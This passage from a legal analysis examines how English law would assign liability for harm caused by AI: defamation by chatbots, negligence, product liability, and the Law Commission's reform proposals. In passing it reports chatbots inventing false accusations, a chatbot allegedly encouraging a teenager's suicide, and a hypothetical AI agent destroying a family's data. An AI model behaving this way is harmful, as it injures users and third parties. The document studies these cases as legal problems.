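A large company may escape liability in deceit where the dealer would not. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent innocently gave a false description of a bungalow whose owner knew about its defects. The Court of Appeal refused to combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement to establish fraud. Similarly, a company's engineer might know that a chatbot invents service histories but not that the sales department uses it, while the sales manager might not know about the fault. Neither is dishonest, so the company is probably not liable in deceit, although it may well have been negligent.

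A claimant who can prove fraud can recover losses that nobody could have foreseen. The defendant cannot reduce the damages by blaming her for being gullible, and no disclaimer protects him from liability for his own fraud.

### Defamation and publication

A claimant in defamation must show that a statement referred to her, that the defendant published it to someone else, and that it was defamatory. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) applies these requirements to AI. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the statement must also have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. She does not have to prove that the defendant was careless or that the statement was false, and a defendant who says it was true must prove it.

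Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the claimant. If a dentist asks a chatbot about herself and it answers that she was convicted of fraud, nobody has defamed her. If a patient asks and gets the same answer, the statement has been published, but it is unclear who published it.

In the draft, the taskforce divided publishers into primary and secondary. A primary publisher, such as a newspaper, creates the defamatory material, and a secondary publisher, such as a bookshop, passes on what others created. Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce asked whether the creator of an autonomous AI could be a primary publisher of its output, or was more likely to be a secondary one, protected by statute.

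That division fits AI badly because it depends on somebody having written the words. The 2013 Act generally stops a claimant from suing a secondary publisher if she can reasonably sue the author, editor or commercial publisher instead. With a chatbot there may be no such person, so the dentist might be able to sue the developer. But the developer would have a defence under the Defamation Act 1996 if it had taken reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that it was contributing to a defamatory statement. In that case, nobody might be liable for the accusation, although a newspaper that published it would have had to pay damages.

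The final statement replaces the division with the question of whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. The taskforce gives two factors that make this more likely:

- the person manually reviews the AI's output before publication
- the person deliberately uses the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

A news website that publishes AI-written match reports satisfies the second of these even if no journalist reads them. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that even a foundation model developer that has only licensed its model might be a publisher if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication.

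The idea resembles *Byrne v Deane* (1937), in which the owners of a golf club left a rhyme about a member on the club's notice board. The Court of Appeal held that they had published the rhyme by not taking it down, but that it was not defamatory. A developer that runs its own model can often filter a false claim about a named dentist once she complains, but it cannot do so in copies that others have downloaded.

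Developers, too, can cite a case, *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), in which a training company complained that Google's search results displayed extracts calling its courses a scam. The High Court held that Google was not the publisher, because its software had produced the extracts automatically and nobody at Google had chosen the words. The dentist would reply that a chatbot composes a new accusation, whereas a search engine copies what other people have written.

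The new test is better and more flexible than the old one, but no clearer. It no longer depends on finding an author, and it gives a firm answer for businesses that publish AI-written articles. For a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about his dentist, the taskforce says only that the legal answer is "highly fact-specific". Neither factor clearly applies, since nobody reviewed the output and it is debatable whether a private answer to one user is a statement to the public.

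### Defences that depend on belief

Some defences to defamation depend on what the defendant thought. The defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. The public interest defence requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. If an AI wrote an article and nobody read it before it was published, nobody held the opinion or the belief.

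CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the taskforce, in its draft, thought these two defences were unlikely to be available without human review. Whittaker reports that the final version similarly concludes that several common defences will not cover wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed. Truth is still a defence because it depends on the facts, not on anyone's belief.

Two further defences are uncertain. The 1996 Act protects people who are not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement. Section 5 of the 2013 Act protects website operators from liability for what other people post on their sites. The section 5 defence relies on a procedure for contacting the person who posted the statement, and a court may decide that no person posted an AI-generated statement.

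These rules create a dilemma about human review. Morgan (2026) writes in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* that someone who manually reviews output before publication will be liable as an editor, but that the defences based on belief are lost without a review. A news website should read its articles, because it is a publisher anyway. A company that only supplies a chatbot has more reason to hesitate, since checking answers before they reach users could turn it into a publisher.

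### Defamation claims over AI output

Lawyers' accounts of the final statement mention no English judgment on defamation by a chatbot. Morgan wrote in September 2026 that the English courts had mostly dealt with AI's effects on litigation itself, and that substantive claims would take time to arrive.

The American case *Walters v OpenAI* arose in 2023, when a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely answered that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. The journalist soon realised this was wrong and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that, given ChatGPT's warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had proved neither fault nor loss.

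Walters would probably have lost in England as well. Fault would not have mattered there, but an accusation that only one person read, and did not believe, can hardly cause serious harm. According to Enyo Law, the taskforce also thinks a clear notice that output is AI-generated and may be wrong can affect both what the words mean and whether they cause serious harm. Fewer people will believe a chatbot that is notorious for inventing things, so the serious harm test helps the developer of an unreliable chatbot more than the developer of a good one, whose rare false accusations people will take seriously.

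Other claimants have been more successful. The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over AI output that falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025. The following month, a court in Hamburg granted the campaign group Campact an interim injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had posted on X a false statement about the group's funding. Under the taskforce's test, a chatbot that posts publicly from its own account is a much easier case than one that answers a private question, because the company has deployed it to publish to the world.

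### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

In response to the draft's section on false statements, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) asked the taskforce to consider who would be liable if a chatbot designed to help with mental health encouraged a user to harm himself or others. The law of misstatement fits this case poorly. "You should do it tonight" is not a statement of fact, so it cannot be false, and the harm, unlike the pension saver's, does not come from relying on wrong information.

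Ordinary negligence fits better because it does not require a false statement. The claimant can say that the developer carelessly designed a product that responds to suicidal messages with encouragement, or released it without testing for this. In the draft, the taskforce thought that the real negligence behind harmful output would typically lie in such decisions. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) concludes from this that most harm from false AI statements will lead to negligence claims against developers. That is a sensible approach to physical injury, but it cannot be right for the saver's £4,000, since ordinary negligence rarely covers purely financial loss.

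None of the lawyers' accounts of the final statement reports a direct answer to APIL. The closest is the general principle on foreseeable physical harm from a foreseeable use. *Raine v OpenAI* is a California case over ChatGPT's alleged part in the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His parents sued for wrongful death in August 2025, according to JOE's *ChatGPT's final messages teenager before he took his own life* (2025). Counsel's *Chatbot related harm* describes wider American litigation that combines negligence with product liability and consumer law, and the claim in *Garcia v Character* treats the chatbot as a product.

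If a chatbot is sold specifically to distressed people, it should be fairly easy to establish in England that the provider owes them a duty of care, because it invites them to depend on the chatbot. The provider might argue that the user's own decision broke the chain of causation. The House of Lords rejected that argument in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), where a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The police had a duty to guard against his suicide, so it did not break the chain, but the court halved the damages because he was partly responsible for his own death.

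A warning that the chatbot "is not a substitute for professional help" would not exclude liability, because a business cannot exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. Effective safeguards, such as ending the conversation and connecting the user to a crisis line, would be evidence that the provider took reasonable care.

The claim is harder to prove if the chatbot does not encourage self-harm but fails to detect that a user is getting worse. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes a test of UK law against this scenario, in which the user becomes dependent on the chatbot and withdraws from other people. English law does not usually make anyone liable for failing to help a stranger, so the user would have to show that the provider had taken on responsibility for his welfare. He would also have to show that he had a recognised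 psychiatric illness, because distress and loneliness are not enough.

Outer Temple Chambers suggest a way to judge errors by health chatbots. When a professional has misread data, the courts have sometimes decided for themselves what the data showed instead of deferring to professional opinion under *Bolam*. In *Penney v East Kent* (2000), the court did this with cervical screening slides. A judge could similarly read a user's messages and decide whether they showed an obvious risk of suicide. If the chatbot got this wrong, the claimant would still have to show that a careful developer would have built one that got it right.

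APIL's question also covered a chatbot that encourages its user to attack someone else. The victim would have the weakest claim, because she never used the chatbot and would have to show that her case fell within one of the taskforce's narrow exceptions for deliberate misuse.

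## Liability without fault and the proposals to extend it

Most of the claims the taskforce describes fail unless the claimant can prove carelessness. But English law already makes some people pay for harm that was not their own fault. An employer pays for harm caused by its employees' mistakes, a hospital for harm caused by some of the work it hands to others, a manufacturer for harm caused by defective goods, and a motor insurer for harm caused by a car that drives itself. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission proposed extending the rules on defective goods to software and AI.

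### Employers and vicarious liability

An employer is vicariously liable when an employee commits a tort that is closely connected with the job. Software has no legal personality and cannot commit a tort, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. Mishcon de Reya report that the taskforce took this view in its draft and kept it in the final statement. This holds even if a business controls its software more closely than it controls any of its staff.

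An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses AI. Suppose a mechanic asks a chatbot how tightly to fasten a car's wheel bolts instead of looking in the manual. The chatbot gives the wrong figure, and a wheel comes off and hits a pedestrian. The mechanic was careless, so his garage must compensate the pedestrian, even if it trained and supervised him well.

A rule against using chatbots might not protect the garage from liability. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct rival buses. One did so anyway and caused a crash, and the company was liable because he was still doing his job, though in a way it had banned. An employer is much less likely to be liable when the employee is acting for his own purposes. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee with a grudge put his colleagues' payroll data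 online, and the Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable. A firm would probably not be liable either if an employee used its AI tools to harass a former partner.

### Hospitals and non-delegable duties

The taskforce's main example of a non-delegable duty is that of an NHS trust, which cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer of a defective diagnostic tool. According to A&O Shearman, the trust is liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and must seek a contribution from the developer.

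The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered brain damage during a school swimming lesson that an independent contractor had arranged. The Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty because it had taken charge of a vulnerable child and then handed part of its own job to someone else. The authority would therefore be liable if the people running the lesson had been careless.

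A trust could resist the taskforce's example by arguing that nobody was careless. In *Woodland* the court treated the contractor's negligence as one of the conditions of liability, so a non-delegable duty does not guarantee a good result. If the developer built and tested the tool properly and it still missed a tumour, the patient may get nothing from either the trust or the developer. Mishcon de Reya writes that someone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if they were not negligent in allowing the use of AI. This means that the trust itself need not have been at fault, but somebody must have been.

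The trust could also argue that it bought a tool and delegated nothing. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a piece of metal flew off a badly made tool and injured a workman's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the flaw. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969, but not for patients. The argument is fairly good where the software only highlights suspicious areas for a radiologist, but much weaker where it reads scans alone, because the software is then doing work that the trust undertook to do for the patient.

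If the trust pays, it normally has two years from the judgment or settlement to claim a contribution from the developer. The court decides what share is fair, which can be the whole sum. But the trust recovers nothing if the developer is insolvent, and the purchase contract may limit the claim. That is hard on the trust, but the trust, unlike the patient, chose the developer.

Mandagere mentions two other non-delegable duties. Employers must provide a safe system of work, and people who arrange dangerous operations on the highway owe a duty to road users. A council whose contractor uses an autonomous digger on a busy road might therefore be liable to a cyclist for the contractor's carelessness.

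### The Consumer Protection Act 1987

Under Part 1 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* (CPA 1987), the producer of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, whether or not the producer was careless. The injured person does not need to have bought the product.

Suppose a fridge catches fire. It burns the owner's hand, destroys £4,000 of her furniture and ruins £9,000 of stock in the café downstairs. The main rules are these:

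- A product means goods or electricity, and it includes components. The fridge is a product, and so is its thermostat.
- The producer is the manufacturer, a business that sells the fridge under its own brand, or whoever imported it into the UK. The shop is liable only if it fails to identify its supplier.
- The fridge is defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". A court considers any warnings, how people were likely to use the fridge, and when the producer supplied it.
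- The owner can claim for her hand and her furniture, but not for the fridge itself. The café cannot claim for its stock, because the Act excludes business property. It also excludes purely financial loss and property claims of £275 or less.
- The producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the fridge. It also has one if scientific and technical knowledge at that time would not have allowed it to discover the defect, which lawyers call the development risks defence.
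- The owner has three years to sue from when she was injured or could reasonably have known that she had a claim. Her right to sue ends in any event ten years after the producer supplied the fridge, a limit known as the long-stop.

The producer cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude any of this liability to the injured person.

Judges have disagreed about how strict the test of defect is. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for much of the period it had no test to identify it. The judge still held that the infected blood was defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and he thought it irrelevant that the service could not have avoided the risk. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), part of a man's artificial hip broke after three years. The judge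 held that the part was not defective, taking into account that any design involves compromises and that the manufacturer had warned surgeons about breakages.

If courts treat a scan-reading tool like the blood, almost every tumour it misses could count as the result of a defect, but if they treat it like the hip, a tool that misses a few tumours may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

The blood case also suggests that the development risks defence will be fairly weak for AI. The blood service could not use the defence because the general risk was known, even though nobody could identify the infected bags. Developers know that chatbots produce false information, so a developer could hardly call a made-up drug dose an undiscoverable kind of defect, even if nobody could have predicted that particular answer.

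### AI in a fridge and AI as an online service

The CPA 1987 applies to AI inside a physical product. In its draft, the taskforce used the example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The owner has to show that the fridge was defective, but it does not matter whether the fault was in the AI or in a capacitor.

Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that pure software, by contrast, is unlikely to count as "goods". Suppose a hospital buys a scanner whose built-in software misses a tumour. The scanner is a product, so the patient may be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving fault. If the hospital instead sends images from an ordinary scanner to the same software on a cloud company's computers, the patient suffers the same harm but probably has to prove negligence. Mills & Reeve therefore think strict liability is unlikely to apply to most AI tools that professionals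 use.

This distinction made more sense when people bought software in a box. In the 1996 *St Albans* case, one judge said that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program by itself was not. Few businesses now buy software on a disk, and it would be odd if a patient's rights depended on whether the hospital's software came on one.

Bad advice may fall outside the Act even when it comes in a physical product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of its physical nature. English courts do not have to follow the decision, which came after Brexit, but they can take it into account, so the maker of a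 smart speaker that gives dangerous medical advice could cite it.

### APIL's objections to the fridge example

The taskforce wrote in paragraph 98 of its draft that it "would not expect an AI system to cause complications in a product liability case". The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) called this "misleading". It raised concerns about overseas defendants and access to software, and pointed out that the owner of a burnt fridge may have to prove that an extension lead did not start the fire.

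APIL is right about the burden of proof. In *Hufford v Samsung* (2014), another claim over a fridge-freezer, the owner did not have to identify the precise fault. He still lost, because the judge found that the fire had started outside the appliance. But this problem has long existed with electrical goods, so it doesn't show that AI complicates anything.

A better objection concerns software updates. APIL asked whether an AI update could change a product so much that the original producer was no longer responsible for it. It also asked whether the ten-year limit would run from the sale of the product or from the update.

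The position is arguably worse than APIL suggests. Suppose a manufacturer sells a safe fridge in 2026 and sends it a faulty update in 2028 that makes it overheat. The fridge was not defective when the manufacturer supplied it, so the manufacturer has a defence. The update came over the internet, so it is probably not a product. The owner could argue that a fridge that accepts dangerous updates was never safe, but if that fails, she has to prove negligence. The taskforce's fridge example is therefore sound only for faults present when the fridge left the manufacturer.

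### Automated vehicles

Parliament has already created strict liability for one kind of AI. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes its insurer compensate the people it injures, whether or not anyone was careless. It is then up to the insurer, not the injured person, to claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

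The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on a government list. APIL said in February 2026 that the list was empty, although cars that steer and control their own speed under a driver's supervision were already in use on British roads. APIL wants strict liability for every vehicle with automated features, even if the vehicle was not driving itself at the time. That seems to go too far, because a driver who runs a red light with the system switched off is an ordinary careless driver, and her compulsory insurance already covers the victim.

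The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended wider reforms in January 2022. Lucy McCormick, who later helped draft the taskforce's statement, described them as a shift away from the human driver and towards new systems of safety assurance (McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*). Parliament enacted many of the reforms in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which replaces the list with a system for authorising vehicles.

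APIL complained that the taskforce's draft did not mention the 2018 Act, and Mishcon de Reya do not list it among the main additions to the final version. Leaving it out of the draft was odd, because the taskforce's definition of AI covers self-driving cars and the Act is the clearest example of Parliament deciding that negligence was not enough for an autonomous technology.

### The Law Commission's proposals

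The Law Commission announced its review in December 2025. It wrote in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) that the CPA 1987 was "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027. The current proposals are provisional, and only Parliament can enact them.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* page gives two main reasons for reform. The Act's focus on physical goods no longer matches what people buy, and even for physical goods the Act has not always provided the simple route to compensation that Parliament intended. There are few reported cases, and they suggest that claimants have great difficulty proving defect and causation in complex technical disputes.

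#### Products and producers

The Law Commission would define "product" to include software and AI systems, however the customer receives them. The patient whose scan went to a cloud company would then be in much the same position as one whose hospital bought the scanner with the software installed. The definition would also include the design features of social media and other online platforms.

More businesses could be liable too, including online marketplaces, companies that store and dispatch goods for others, and the UK authorised representatives of foreign producers. This partly answers APIL's concern about overseas defendants, but it may not help someone who downloads an app directly from a foreign developer with no UK representative.

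#### A structured test of defect

The Law Commission proposes a clearer and more structured framework for deciding whether a product is defective. Courts currently weigh "all the circumstances", and the blood and hip cases show how much the result depends on which circumstances the judge considers relevant.

AI makes the test harder to apply. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that digital products with AI components have "behavior", whereas traditional products have static conditions (Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026)). Negligence law has standards for the behaviour of people and companies, but product liability law has none for the behaviour of products. When a scan-reading tool misses a tumour, often no part of it has broken, because even a working tool finds most tumours but not all.

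A court therefore needs something to compare an AI tool with when deciding whether it is defective. In the Swedish breast screening trial, screening with AI missed fewer cancers than two radiologists did, so it was not defective compared with them. It might be defective compared with a rival tool that missed half as many cancers, and it plainly was compared with a tool that missed none. The test of defect will determine who pays in far more AI cases than the definition of "product" will, so the choice of comparison is probably the most important detail in the reform.

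A product is not defective under the Act merely because the producer later supplied a safer one. That rule is fair to a kettle manufacturer, but a software company can send its improvement to every existing customer. The Law Commission's terms of reference question whether the rule should protect a company that could have done so.

#### The presumption of defect

In cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, the Law Commission would let a court presume that a product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. Suppose a developer has retired the version of an AI tool that read a patient's scan, and nobody can test it. Under the present law, the patient may have no way to prove a defect. With a presumption, the developer would have to produce its test results and show that the tool was safe.

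The Law Commission combines this with a mechanism for sharing the risk. A court might, for example, reduce the damages to reflect how doubtful the case is. If a patient has lost £300,000 and there is a 40 per cent chance that the tool was defective, she would get £120,000. She would get nothing under the ordinary rule, and the full £300,000 under a presumption that the developer could not rebut. Reducing damages in this way would depart from cases such as *Gregg v Scott*.

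Under a presumption of defect, patients would still have to prove causation, which is the harder problem for many of them. Even a patient who proves that an update was faulty must show that the old version would have found her tumour.

#### Psychiatric harm and lost data

Freshfields noted that the terms of reference did not mention psychological harm, although the EU's new rules cover it. The Law Commission has since proposed a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm. The Act already defines personal injury to include impairment of a person's mental condition, so the difficulty is deciding when someone with no physical injury can claim. This is important for companion chatbots and social media, which rarely cause physical injury directly.

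The Law Commission also proposes compensation for destroyed or corrupted data. If an AI agent wipes a family's photographs today, the family will struggle to show that it has lost "property". Even under the proposal, the photographs would be hard to value, since most of the loss is sentimental. A related proposal would cover property used for both work and private life, such as a self-employed designer's laptop.

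#### Time limits

The ten-year limit would start again if the producer substantially modified a product. If a manufacturer supplied a fridge in January 2020 and rewrote its control software in January 2028, the limit would move from January 2030 to January 2038. This would answer APIL's question about updates, although lawyers would argue about which updates were substantial.

For latent harm, which takes years to appear, the limit would be 25 years. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) argues for this change, calling it "a measured reform, not a radical one". The present limit can end a claim before the injured person could have known that she had one. This is a strong argument in the case of implants and chemicals. It matters less for most AI, whose mistakes tend to come to light within a few years, but it could matter if AI helped to design an implant.

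### The EU's new rules

The Law Commission's proposals closely resemble the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* points out that the Directive applies only to products that reach the market after that date.

| | CPA 1987 now | Law Commission's proposals | EU directive |
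|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplied online | Probably not a product | A product | A product, except free open-source software supplied outside a business |
| Proof of defect | The claimant proves it | A court could presume it in exceptional cases | A court can presume it in several situations |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Not covered | Covered | Covered, unless used for professional purposes |
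| Psychiatric harm | Covered in principle | New framework | Covered if medically recognised |
| Final time limit | 10 years | 10 years, or 25 for latent harm | 10 years, or 25 for latent personal injury |

CMS note that the directive is generally seen as favouring claimants. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if the defendant refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke mandatory safety rules. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The help with causation could benefit a patient more than anything in the Law Commission's list, which mentions a presumption of defect but not of causation.

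The directive also covers the faulty fridge update. A manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was an update under its control, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants suing in negligence, but they would still have had to prove fault. The EU's product liability rules do not cover purely financial loss, so without the directive, people in the EU who suffer such loss because of AI have to rely on national law. EU law is therefore not as far ahead of English law as supporters of reform sometimes imply.

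The EU's rules will affect British companies anyway. As Chambers points out, many supply chains cross borders, and UK claimants may sometimes have parallel claims in the EU. A British developer that sells to French hospitals will need insurance against strict liability even if UK law never changes, so a similar reform at home would cost it less. The reform would be a new burden for a developer that sells only in Britain.

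### Liability for cyber breaches

The government has said that it may go beyond injury and damage to consumers' property. In the Budget of 28 October 2026, it promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and to "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that this work will build on the Law Commission's review. The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and ministers have not said whether they are considering claims by victims, legal duties on software companies, or both.

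The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Most of that was lost business, which neither the CPA 1987 nor the Law Commission's listed proposals would cover. If software companies were strictly liable for losses on that scale, a single flaw could bankrupt almost any of them, so a requirement of carelessness or a cap on damages looks much more likely than uncapped strict liability.

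Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations take effect in December 2027, regulators can fine the makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines may prevent breaches, but they do not compensate businesses for losses such as a month's sales.

### The arguments over strict liability

The economic case for strict liability is that it makes developers take precautions that outsiders cannot check. Suppose a developer could spend £100,000 on a test that would prevent £150,000 of injuries. Under negligence, it has a financial reason to run the test only if a court might later discover that a careful developer would have run it. Otherwise, skipping the test saves £100,000. Under strict liability, skipping the test costs the developer £150,000 in damages, so it runs the test. The economist Steven Shavell set out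 the general theory in 1980. The theory fits AI well because courts will often struggle to work out what careful development would have involved.

The main danger of liability without fault is that the developer pays for the harm its product does but is not paid for all the harm it prevents. Breast screening with AI appears to miss fewer cancers than screening by radiologists, but it still misses some. If the AI's developer had to pay for every missed cancer, while a hospital that relied on radiologists paid only for careless mistakes, the law would discourage the use of AI in screening. Making developers liable only for defective products prevents this, provided that courts compare the AI with radiologists rather than expect it to catch every cancer.

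Strict liability may also make users less careful. A hospital that knows the developer will pay has less reason to check the tool's results, although the developer can claim a contribution if the hospital was negligent.

#### Insurance

Unlike a patient, a developer can spread the cost of accidents. If a scan-reading tool reads a million scans a year and causes £5 million of losses, the developer can cover the losses by adding £5 to the price of each scan. The Law Commission thinks a clear liability regime would also help insurers price the risk.

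Insurers prefer to cover accidents that happen independently of each other, but a fault in one AI model can affect every customer on the same day. American insurers have already asked to exclude widespread AI losses. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also does not require producers to buy insurance, so a claimant who wins a strict liability claim against an uninsured start-up with no money recovers nothing. The rules for automated vehicles handle this better because they combine strict liability with compulsory insurance.

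#### Innovation

Martin reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against making software companies liable, arguing that liability would stifle innovation. Its members would save money if lawmakers agreed, but the history of medical implants in the United States gives the argument some support.

In the late 1980s, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a small amount of material for each one. DuPont won these cases at great expense, then stopped selling its materials to makers of permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that patents for implants fell compared with patents for other medical devices. A foundation model developer that earns little from hospitals could similarly respond to strict liability by banning medical use of its model.

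The CPA 1987 partly addresses this problem by giving the maker of a component a defence if the defect is entirely the result of the finished product's design, or of instructions from the finished product's maker. A laboratory could use this defence if an application developer built a dangerous medical tool on a sound model. The laboratory would still have to pay lawyers to prove the defence, and legal costs drove DuPont out of the market.

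#### Fairness

Strict liability seems fair to the extent that developers profit from AI and injured strangers do not. It also places much of the responsibility on the companies that design the systems, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants. But a developer with enough bargaining power could demand an indemnity from its customers, so a small deployer might end up paying.

Extending strict liability to software would also treat similar patients differently. A patient could recover £300,000 if a defective AI tool missed their tumour, but would get nothing if a careful radiologist missed it. The law already makes a similar distinction between a defective artificial hip and a careful surgeon's mistake. But as software takes over more of the radiologist's work, more patients' compensation will depend on whether software or a person made the mistake, which is unrelated to their needs.

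### Whether the proposals contradict the taskforce

In December 2025 the Law Commission called the CPA 1987 unfit for purpose. In a draft published a month later, the taskforce concluded that existing law could provide redress for harm from AI. The two positions can be reconciled because the taskforce accepts that the Act is unlikely to cover pure software. CMS report that the taskforce left that problem to the Law Commission's review in its draft, and Whittaker reports that the final statement also refers to the review. The proposal to treat software as a product would therefore fill a gap that the taskforce acknowledged.

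The Law Commission's proposal would extend a general Act to all software, not only AI. It would cover, for example, a spreadsheet whose faulty formula leads a nurse to give the wrong dose. A lawyer could therefore support the proposal and still agree with the taskforce that AI needs no law of its own.

There is more tension over the reasons for reform. The Law Commission's terms of reference cite AI's opacity and autonomy as possible grounds for easing the claimant's burden of proof, but the taskforce thought the ordinary rules could generally deal with both. If opacity justifies a presumption of defect, a claimant who has to sue in negligence over an equally opaque system has a good argument for similar help.

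Vos criticises the EU's product rules because it may be unclear whether an online service is software or merely uses it. The same criticism applies equally to the Law Commission's definition. A company that sells automated scan readings could argue that, like a human radiologist, it supplies a diagnosis and not a product.

Even if Parliament adopts all the proposals, many of those harmed by AI will still have to rely on the law the taskforce describes. The pension saver with a £4,000 tax bill and the insurer whose claims assistant approved invalid claims have suffered only financial loss, so neither could use the new rules, however defective the software was.
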